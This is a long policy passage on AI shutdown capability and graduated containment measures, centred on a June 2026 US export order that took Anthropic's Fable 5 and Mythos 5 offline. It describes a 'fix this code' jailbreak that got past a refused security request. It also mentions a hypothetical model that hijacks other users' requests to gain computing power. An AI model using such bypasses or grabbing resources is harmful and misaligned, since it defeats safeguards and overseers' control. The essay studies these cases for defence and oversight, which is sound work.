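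A company that charges for each request needs to be able to turn away customers who do not pay. It has much less commercial reason to practice stopping its own researchers or to track every derivative on a partner's cloud. A legal duty could require it to do both. According to Perez, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do not provide for halting a model that is already running. Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard goes somewhat further by telling developers to describe how they would roll back a system or turn features off, and how long each would take to reach every place the system runs. But it assumes developers can already do this and does not require them to build the capability.

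Customers put some pressure on developers to make their models stoppable. Bhargava told TechTarget that companies are already asking AI suppliers for stop provisions in their contracts. However, a bank that negotiates a way to stop an agent in its own systems has little reason to pay for stopping the same model everywhere else. Bhargava also expects opposition to a legal duty, because the function is costly to build and existing products may not have it.

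A law can also require evidence that the capability works. SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety protocol with objective requirements, detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them. An auditor could have checked the developer's shutdown plans against the protocol.

### Testing and drills

In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed the man for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents cannot prove that the campaign worked, but the first shows that installing a stop button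 does not ensure that anyone will press it in time.

An AI developer's shutdown drill would time each step, from the decision to the last confirmation. It would involve partner cloud providers and sometimes take place at night. The organizers could also leave one running copy of the model off the inventory to see whether staff find it.

Turning off a popular model for practice would disrupt its customers, so a developer might rehearse in one region or on an old version. That rehearsal could miss faults that appear only at full scale. US pipeline safety rules allow a similar compromise. Operators that rely on certain hand-operated emergency valves must hold an annual drill under simulated worst-case conditions, but they generally need to close the valve only a quarter of the way.

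### How fast is "promptly"?

Neither SB 1047 nor the AI Kill Switch Act sets a fixed time limit for a shutdown. SB 1047 uses the word "promptly" but doesn't define it. By contrast, a 2022 rule from the US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration requires operators of many new and replaced pipelines to close the valves needed to isolate a rupture as soon as practicable, and within 30 minutes of identifying it. Identification may come some time after the pipe bursts. A similar rule for AI would have to define when the time limit starts, because a company could spend days deciding whether a model's behavior was dangerous.

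California's AI Transparency Act gives a developer 96 hours to revoke a company's license after discovering that the company has modified the licensed system so that it can no longer include a required disclosure about the origin of its output. That deadline may be reasonable for a labeling failure, but it would be much too slow for agents attacking a network.

The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 is one real example of how long it takes to cut off users' access, which is one part of a full shutdown. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that the government called the company at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos. A letter imposing export controls followed at about 5:30 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. The technical work may have taken much less than those four and a half hours, which presumably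 included time to read the letter and decide how to comply.

A single time limit for the whole process would be too long for the urgent steps or too short for the rest. A developer should be able to refuse new requests within minutes, but ending agents' tasks safely might take an hour, and proving that no copy is running could take days. Regulators could set a separate limit for each step, based on the times developers achieve in drills. They would have to be careful with very short limits. A company that has ten minutes to comply and faces a large fine may cut off all its customers, including hospitals, because it has no time to identify them.

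Perez observes that regulators can set a speed limit that makes a train's stopping time safe, even though no rule can shorten the time it needs to stop. If drills showed that a developer needed an hour to halt its agents, a regulator could likewise limit what those agents may do in an hour without human approval.

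## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use two models the company had released three days earlier. By that night, nobody outside the company could use them. Both models were available again by July 1. According to Rozenshtein, the government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

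### The models and the quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share the same underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a program that lets selected organizations use Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix software flaws. Fable 5 was for the public. Its classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers, blocked anything that looked like help with hacking and passed the request to an older model, Opus 4.8.

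Anthropic was already in conflict with the government over a Pentagon contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On February 27 and March 3, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, they also told every federal agency to permanently stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The court called the record supporting these actions "slim" and ruled for Anthropic in August. In September, a federal appeals court upheld a separate designation made under a different law, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported.

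Mythos had also caused friction between Anthropic and the government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government approved a list of 111 organizations to receive an earlier version, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Some reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company at the government's request. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

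### From a phone call to a shutdown

In the week of the launch, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, or a way around the safeguards, for Fable 5, and Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies.

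The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the letter came with a threat of criminal charges. The license requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not permanent residents. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* adds that it would last until the department sent another letter changing or rescinding it.

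The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the letter did not order a general shutdown. Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The company could apply for licenses through a government website, but that could not keep a consumer service running that Friday evening. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone and left its other models running.

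### How serious was the flaw?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who previously ran AI policy at the White House, gave the administration's account on X the following day. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or pull the model. Sacks said the result enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Reece (2026) quotes him as saying that the administration had acted "reluctantly" and was surprised that a company known for safety would reject a reasonable request.

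Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. The company said the letter contained no details of the danger and officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. In its view, the technique was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the vulnerabilities this exposed were minor, already known, and within the ability of other public models to find. Anthropic also said testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly. It suspected no developer could make a model impossible to jailbreak.

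Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's report, described the method in more detail. According to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026), the researchers gave Fable 5 code with known vulnerabilities and asked it to look for security problems, but it refused. When they asked it to "fix this code" instead, it wrote patches, and the researchers manually turned its output into scripts to test them. An attacker could use the same method, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Moussouris argued that defenders need this ability every day and that Anthropic could not meaningfully remove it without making the model worse for them.

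Anthropic later ran the test on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. These results strongly support the claim that this jailbreak gave attackers little they did not already have. They do not rule out a worse jailbreak, and only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

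Whether that matters depends on the test a government applies. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes between testing whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do and testing only whether it has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defense relies on the first test. There is also an argument for the second, since nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, but that test would justify restricting nearly every frontier model, and the government did not restrict GPT-5.5.

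The two accounts are more compatible than Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, suggests in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, where he writes that they cannot both be true. Anthropic could have refused the request because it considered the flaw trivial. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic also did not need the government to tell it about the flaw, since Amazon had already reported it. The deadline is harder to defend. Anthropic later trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also interrupts harmless coding work more often, but it did not announce this until June 30. If Anthropic could not fix the flaw in 90 minutes, its only real choice that afternoon was whether to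 withdraw the model.

Several people suspected other motives. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, while Sacks denied that the dispute had played a part. Kahn relays an Axios report in which an unnamed source said hiring Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat", may have contributed to the controls. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it. That fear would at least explain the form of the order better than the jailbreak does, because an American criminal can use the prompt "fix this code" as easily as a foreign one.

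### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Tom Brown, a co-founder, later met Lutnick, while Amodei stayed out of the negotiations to reduce friction. Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it dealt with their security concerns.

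On June 18, four House members from both parties, including Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence the department had, whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, who could restore access, and by what criteria (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Of the bills Lieu and Obernolte introduced five weeks later, only Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would require an order to state the criteria for restoring access.

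Mythos 5 returned first, after Lutnick allowed Anthropic on June 26 to provide it to a list of approved organizations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the permission included those organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, but the public still could not use it. That sequence makes sense if officials were worried mainly about unknown users, since they knew who would get Mythos 5.

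The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after withdrawing it. The company promised to restore the model on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible.

It is less clear when every Mythos 5 user regained access. On June 30, Anthropic said it had restored the model for a set of US organizations and was still coordinating with the government about the other domestic and foreign members of Glasswing. On July 1 it announced that access to both models was restored, but did not say whether this included the remaining members. Some foreign partners may therefore have waited longer, even though the legal restriction had ended.

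A flaw in one model led Anthropic not only to repair it but also to make commitments about later models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three promises that Lutnick gave as the reason for lifting the controls. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to report malicious activity, and to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick warned that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Anthropic also publicly committed to giving officials earlier access to models with new abilities relevant to national security.

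### Was remote use an export?

Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, uses these letters to tell one company privately that it now needs a license for something. The requirement applies immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation usually needs. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

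Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not have to. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licenses, but they do not have to approve a letter that imposes a license requirement. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler also rejected the suggestion that a phone call had prompted the action and attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risks.

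The letter cited two legal provisions. One lets the bureau require licenses where there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence agencies will use a product. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that this provision covers a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, whereas the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality and identified no military intelligence use. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said this second provision required.

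Even with a valid basis for controls, the department could restrict only exports. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This probably covers a foreign engineer at Anthropic who handles the model's weights. The most natural reading excludes customers, because they never receive the weights or the code.

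The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that merely having potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service that export rules do not cover. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law had not traditionally covered such access.

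The government had two possible replies. The first is that enough access to a model amounts to a transfer of the technology, because a user can send it huge numbers of questions and train another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, which is called distillation. But the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs, even though a programmer can work backward from one to something like its source code. The second reply, which Rozenshtein suggests, is that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon. That could justify blocking those answers, but the letter restricted the models and not particular answers. It is a weak basis for barring a foreigner from using the model to write a cover letter.

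Lawyers disagreed about how badly this damaged the government's case. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also raise free-speech problems. The order was legally strongest as applied to employees who handled the weights and weakest as applied to ordinary customers, but the part about customers shut the models down.

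### The lawsuit

Anthropic objected publicly but obeyed the order and negotiated. The letter threatened criminal penalties, and the company had recently filed confidentially to go public. Legion LegalTech, a US legal software company and Anthropic customer, sued the federal government in Washington on June 23. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion employed developers in Canada and lost access when the restrictions took effect.

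Legion argued that the order went beyond the export control statute and that no existing control category covered models hosted in the cloud. Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and indicated that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

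The case ended without a ruling on any of this, because Legion dropped it after access returned. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that other companies building on American AI still faced the same threat. The government had withdrawn the order before a court could decide whether it was lawful, so it could issue another like it. The AI Kill Switch Act would not have given a customer like Legion a better way to challenge such an order.

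### Costs and reactions

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5, the recalled model, to hundreds of millions of people. Most of them lost little they relied on, because the model was three days old and the company's older models still worked. Recalling a model after a year, when hospitals and banks had built it into their systems, would probably do much more damage.

Security specialists objected most strongly. About 100 signed an open letter, organized by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, arguing that the order took tools from defenders while attackers could use other models. Krikorian wrote that Mozilla's Firefox team had fixed 271 bugs in a single release that Mythos Preview, the earlier version, had found. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 bugs in 281 open-source projects, but only 97 of those bugs had been patched. That gap weakens the case for urgency somewhat, because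 defenders were already short of people to make repairs. The order also did not name Mythos Preview, so organizations with access to it could presumably keep using it.

The order created doubt about Anthropic's plans to sell shares. FutureSearch forecast the order's effect on the company's value during the ban and again after the controls ended. Its pessimistic estimate of the value in 90 days rose from about $627 billion to $720 billion, while its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. Even after the controls ended, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

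Foreign competitors used the order to market their own models. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders, and a Japanese laboratory promised frontier ability without the risk of export controls. They treat these releases as responses to the order. The advertising surely was, but a frontier model takes much longer than a day to train. They also argue that a ban on foreigners would lock most engineers at American laboratories out of their own models. This overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents. European lawmakers complained of an American "kill switch".

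The order made it harder for other American developers to refuse government requests, because it showed what officials could do to a company that refused. Review was voluntary under the executive order that President Trump had signed on June 2, which invited companies to submit new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part.

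### Why a limited order stopped everyone

The South Korean case suggests that Anthropic could quickly cut off one named organization, but it could not sort hundreds of millions of people by nationality in an evening. It risked prosecution if it failed to comply and lost sales if it shut the models down, so the safe way to comply was to stop serving everyone. Reddie (2026) remarks in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose, since it made the order's effect impossible to ignore. Anthropic's public statements don't show such a purpose, and its explanation accounts for the shutdown without one.

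Better identity checks would have helped with Fable 5, but Mythos 5 shows that the wording of the order also mattered. Only about 200 organizations had access to Mythos through Glasswing, and Anthropic knew who they were, but it did not know the nationality of each employee who might use the model. Lutnick's letter of June 26 solved that problem without new technology by approving whole organizations, including their foreign staff. If the first letter had done the same, trusted American companies might never have lost access to Mythos 5.

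The order also made a precise response difficult because, as an export control, it restricted who could receive the technology rather than the behavior that worried officials. Fable 5 already had a mechanism for blocking behavior and sending the request to a weaker model. Anthropic could perhaps have tightened it crudely that evening by refusing most coding requests until it had trained something better, but that would not have satisfied the order. A developer with excellent controls over its model's abilities would have had the same trouble complying.

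### The same case under other laws

The June case came closest to authority alone among the four combinations of capability and authority. No law required Anthropic to be able to withdraw its models, but it withdrew them within hours. Nobody ordered Anthropic to halt training or to stop American employees from using the models, so the withdrawal was much less than a full shutdown.

If the government had lacked the authority, Fable 5 would probably have stayed online, whether or not Anthropic had prepared for a shutdown. Amodei had reportedly refused to withdraw it, and the company regarded the flaw as minor. SB 1047 would have left the decision to Anthropic under its own safety protocol, unless the state's Attorney General persuaded a court to intervene. Anthropic might still have trained the new classifier, and customers would have kept the model meanwhile. That would have been the best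 outcome if Anthropic's tests are right, but if the administration was right about the danger, attackers would have been able to use the jailbreak for another two and a half weeks.

If Anthropic had prepared the capability in advance and officials had had legal authority designed for AI, they could have ordered the company to disable the risky behavior and leave the rest of the model running. The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have permitted such an order, because a jailbreak that people discover is not a covered incident. The FRONTIER Act allows one, but only against an imminent catastrophic risk, and a request to fix some code seems unlikely to have posed one. On this evidence, a law written for AI would have restrained officials more than the old export statute did, but only because both bills set conditions that the June letter did not have to satisfy.

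The episode does not show whether the order prevented any attacks. Anthropic said on June 12 that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to harm, but the model had been public for only three days. The hostility between the company and the administration makes it hard to predict how officials would treat a developer they liked. It is also unclear whether officials were more willing to demand a shutdown because the models were easy to shut down. Every developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it, so there is no similar company without that ability to compare. The nearest comparison is OpenAI, which received a request rather than an order to limit GPT-5.6, but by then it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

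## Measures short of a full shutdown

A developer that hosts its own model can do a lot to contain a danger without turning the model off. O'Brien and colleagues set out the main options in 2023, drawing on how security teams respond to computer break-ins. They also worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw models once other products depended on them. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay within 16 hours of launch, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica within three days, before much had been built on either.

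A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), adds that developers need thresholds for using these measures, along with continuous logging and monitoring. The clearest progress since then has been in classifiers that screen requests.

### Slowing the service

A developer can cap how many prompts an account sends in an hour, how many instructions the model sends to other software, or how many people can use the model. Caps affect agents most because agents work through long chains of requests. In the espionage scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, agents at first used up their hourly requests within minutes, and the misuse began only after the company raised the cap.

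A developer can cap how much each customer uses a model, and any paid service already counts that use. The developer also has to prepare a list of exempt customers beforehand, such as emergency services. A cap mostly burdens heavy users, and someone who asks a few questions a day may never notice it. It does little to prevent harm that could come from a single answer, such as a design for a pathogen. Attackers can also avoid the cap by spreading their work over more accounts.

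### Suspending accounts and patterns of use

Developers routinely suspend accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million bans in the second half of 2025. Users filed 52,000 appeals, and the company reversed 1,700 bans, about 3 percent of those appealed. The reversals don't show how many bans were mistaken, because most banned users did not appeal and some of them may have been innocent.

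A developer can close a user's account, but the user can open another unless the developer can connect accounts to a person, a payment card or a device. When a business builds a product on the model, the developer may see only the business's account. Unless the business passes on some identifier for each customer, the developer can't suspend one customer without cutting off all of them.

Suspending a pattern of use means cutting off every account that behaves in a certain way, for example by submitting code from many companies and asking for the flaws in each. This can stop attackers nobody has investigated yet, but it can also stop a security firm doing the same work for its clients. O'Brien and colleagues warn that patient attackers can space out their actions so that defenders do not connect them.

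Both kinds of suspension usually come after some misuse. If a user has already received and circulated a pathogen design, closing the account will not get it back.

### Disabling one ability

Features such as web browsing, code execution and fine-tuning by customers depend on software around the model, so the developer can switch them off without shutting the model down. The developer can also make long tasks harder by reducing how much text the model can consider at once or by resetting conversations after a set number of exchanges.

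Skills the model learned in training are much harder to remove. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous answers but leaves the underlying ability in place. Removing the ability itself takes experiments and testing, so such a fix is unlikely to be ready in an emergency.

Turning off a feature affects everyone who uses it, and most of them use it harmlessly. Attackers may also be able to do the same work themselves. If the model can no longer run code, they can copy the code it writes and run it on their own machines, much as Amazon's researchers manually turned Fable 5's output into scripts.

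### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

Fable 5's classifiers diverted hacking requests, questions about biology and chemistry, and suspected distillation attempts to Opus 4.8. Users saw a notice each time. Anthropic reported that diversions happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on tests where the classifiers triggered, and about the same as Mythos 5 on other tests.

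To divert dangerous requests to a weaker model, the developer needs spare capacity on that model and classifiers that can tell dangerous requests from ordinary ones. Building the classifiers is the hard part. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before the launch, but it still diverted almost all biology questions at first because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

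Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed the filter that August. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with expert advice, then retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the change reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development. In an emergency, a developer may likewise have to start with a broad filter and narrow it later.

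Classifiers now need much less computing to run. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an early system added 23.7 percent to the computing needed for inference and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system in which a probe that needs little computing checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. This system added about a fortieth as much computing as a single classifier that checked every exchange, and it refused 0.05 percent of real requests. Fable 5's fallback rate is not directly comparable, because it counts whole sessions and the filters covered broader topics.

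Later filters also examine more than the user's words. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5's checks cover files, search results and connected tools, any of which can trigger a fallback. A user could lose access to the stronger model because of something in a document they had not read.

A fallback helps only if the weaker model cannot do the dangerous task. Opus 4.8 could also find the flaws in Amazon's report, so diverting the researchers' requests to it might have made little difference. Attackers may also find a way past the classifiers, and the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward a broadly effective jailbreak in a brief test.

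Fortune (2026) reported that one of Fable 5's original safeguards covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research, and that Anthropic reversed the policy after a backlash. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and ready sooner. It called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguard visible. Customers who don't know they are getting weaker answers cannot complain or switch to another model, which is a good reason for any law on graduated measures to require notice.

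### Using an earlier version or another model

A developer can also return all users to an earlier version of the model. Users lose the newest abilities, but most of their applications should keep working if the developer has kept the old version ready and customers have tested their software with it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining this with exemptions for safety-critical customers. If someone had used a model to design a dangerous pathogen, for example, those customers would keep the current version and everyone else would get the previous generation until the developer had fixed the problem.

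However, the earlier version may have the same fault. In another of their scenarios, a model hijacks other users' requests to obtain more computing power. The company shuts it down and decides not to restore any earlier model until it has checked whether that model could behave the same way.

Suspending one model while others run lets customers choose a replacement. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers could still use Opus 4.8, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted. The developer must be able to control each model separately, and the remaining models need enough computing power to handle the extra traffic. The developer also has to check which products share the same weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did, so suspending only Fable 5 would have left the underlying model running.

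### Choosing a measure

O'Brien and colleagues recommend setting a low threshold for mild measures and a high one for shutdown. When people would be too slow, software can apply some measures automatically, such as blocking a dangerous answer before the user sees it. But frequent false alarms can lead staff to ignore warnings or cause an automatic system to restrict the model unnecessarily.

Jailbreaks show how hard it is to agree on thresholds. After the June order, Anthropic began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft criteria are how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still require, and how easily others could obtain the technique. Such a scale could help a developer decide whether to adjust a filter or withdraw the model, and would give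 officials a common basis for questioning that decision.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a service has 100 million users, and 500 accounts are using its newest model to break into company networks. Each account sends 200 harmful requests a day, for a total of 100,000, and the model helps with all of them. Investigators have identified 400 of the accounts. Suppose also that:

- A rule for suspending accounts by pattern of use catches 95 percent of the attackers and 0.1 percent of ordinary users.
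- A cap of 25 requests a day restricts 5 percent of ordinary users.
- A tenth of ordinary users rely on the model's ability to run code, and half of the harmful requests require it.
- A classifier sends 99 percent of harmful requests to an older model, along with at least one request from 1 percent of ordinary users each day.
- The older model can help with a tenth of the harmful requests.

| Measure | Ordinary users cut off | Ordinary users with reduced service | Successful harmful requests per day |
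|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the 400 known accounts | 0 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Suspend every account that fits the pattern | 100,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Cap requests | 0 | 5 million | 12,500 |
| Disable running code | 0 | 10 million | 50,000 |
| Send risky requests to the older model | 0 | 1 million | 10,900 |
| Return everyone to the older model, or suspend the new one and leave the older one running | 0 | 100 million | 10,000 |
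| Suspend the known accounts and send risky requests to the older model | 0 | 1 million | 2,180 |
| Shut down every model | 100 million | 0 | 0 |

Suspending the known accounts stops 80 percent of the misuse without affecting any ordinary users, but only until the attackers open new accounts. The pattern rule stops more of the misuse. Although its error rate is tiny, more than 99 percent of the people it suspends are innocent, because ordinary users outnumber attackers by about 200,000 to one.

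Returning everyone to the older model prevents only slightly more misuse than diverting the risky requests, but it gives a hundred times as many people worse service. The best combination in the table prevents about 98 percent of the misuse without cutting off any ordinary users.

These comparisons assume that harm increases with the number of successful requests, which is reasonable for ordinary break-ins. But if a single answer could help someone make a biological weapon, 2,180 a day would be far too many, and the company would have good reason to withdraw every model that could provide such an answer. Even after a shutdown, the attackers could still try another company's model.

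### The cost of precision

To act against a few hundred people, a developer has to distinguish them from everyone else. That can require identity checks, stored records and classifiers, and officials could use the same tools to single out people for other reasons.

Anthropic has begun asking some users to verify their identity. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says they may have to show a government-issued photo ID and take a selfie to use certain capabilities or pass a routine check. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, but Anthropic can view them and may have to disclose them in response to valid legal process. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that Anthropic's privacy policy, effective July 8, also covers templates of users' facial geometry.

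These checks might not have let Anthropic comply with the June order by restricting only the users it covered. Anthropic accepts driver's licenses, which often don't show nationality. A foreign passport would not have shown whether the order covered its holder, because the order exempted permanent residents. An order based on nationality gives companies a reason to collect more sensitive information than they need to stop misuse.

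Developers can reduce this burden by checking identities only for the riskiest abilities. In the example, the company could require identification from the 10 million people who run code, but not the other 90 million. Attackers might still use stolen documents or hijack a verified account.

Stored records help developers recognize attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic requires all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar ability to be kept for 30 days, even when customers use them through another company's cloud. It has promised not to train new models on this data and to log every time a person looks at it. But Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns that safety monitoring and potential government visibility are now "adjacent concepts".

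American officials already have ways to reach such records. According to a report by Anthropic, an agency can ask the company to preserve data for 90 days, which could keep a conversation well past its normal deletion date. The request does not itself require Anthropic to disclose the data. The government can also use national security letters to seek limited information about a user's identity. For 2024, Anthropic reported 0 to 99 national security demands, covering 0 to 99 accounts.

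A classifier can screen for almost any topic its designers can describe. A company with a classifier that diverts questions about viruses could retrain it to divert questions about a protest. The work might take weeks, but most of the system would already exist.

A full shutdown needs none of these tools and treats all users alike. No one could hide it from 100 million people, whereas someone whose account disappears may not know that an official was involved.

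### The account-suspension clause

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that poses certain risks. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, these are the risks of a covered incident, a violation of law or a violation of the company's terms of service, and either the company or the Secretary of Homeland Security could identify them.

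The lawyer Nikki Bhargava told TechTarget that the bill's sponsors want a graduated response. Targeted suspension is the main such measure that the bill requires. The Secretary only has to consider the others, which include moving operations that depend on a model to an earlier version of that model.

The clause requires a company to be able to suspend people, but does not by itself oblige it to suspend everyone the Secretary names. Compelling a suspension would require an emergency order, and the risk of someone breaking the terms of service would not justify one.

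Once a covered incident had occurred, the Secretary could order account suspensions, and the bill does not expressly require a suspended account to be connected to the incident. Even an agent's deletion of a software test could technically count as a covered incident. Proportionality should protect unrelated users, but a court might have to decide whether it does.

The grounds for identifying an account are also broad. The bill does not limit "law" to serious crimes or specify how likely a violation must be. Terms of service prohibit much more, and companies write them for their own purposes. Anthropic lists opening an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban, and its terms prohibit using Claude to develop competing models. The Secretary could therefore identify a traveler or a rival company's engineer as a risk, even if neither had endangered anyone. A "use pattern" could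 be a kind of question, so suspending it might cut off people the Secretary had never identified.

The Secretary could also ask a company to suspend an account without issuing an order. A company's terms usually let it suspend users, and it might hesitate to refuse an official who writes its safety rules and can fine it. The bill's requirements to notify users and report to Congress, and the company's right to appeal, apply only after an order. The suspended user could appeal to the company but might never learn that the government had requested the suspension.

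The bill would also let the Secretary subpoena documents to administer the law. Officials might use that power to find accounts in a company's stored records, although privacy laws could limit their access to the conversations.

Letting officials identify accounts is useful because intelligence agencies may learn about a foreign hacking group before the developer does. Congress could keep that benefit while limiting the Secretary's role to accounts that pose a risk of a covered incident. It could also require a written record of every request, including informal ones, and let suspended users challenge the government's reasons.

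## Restarting after a shutdown

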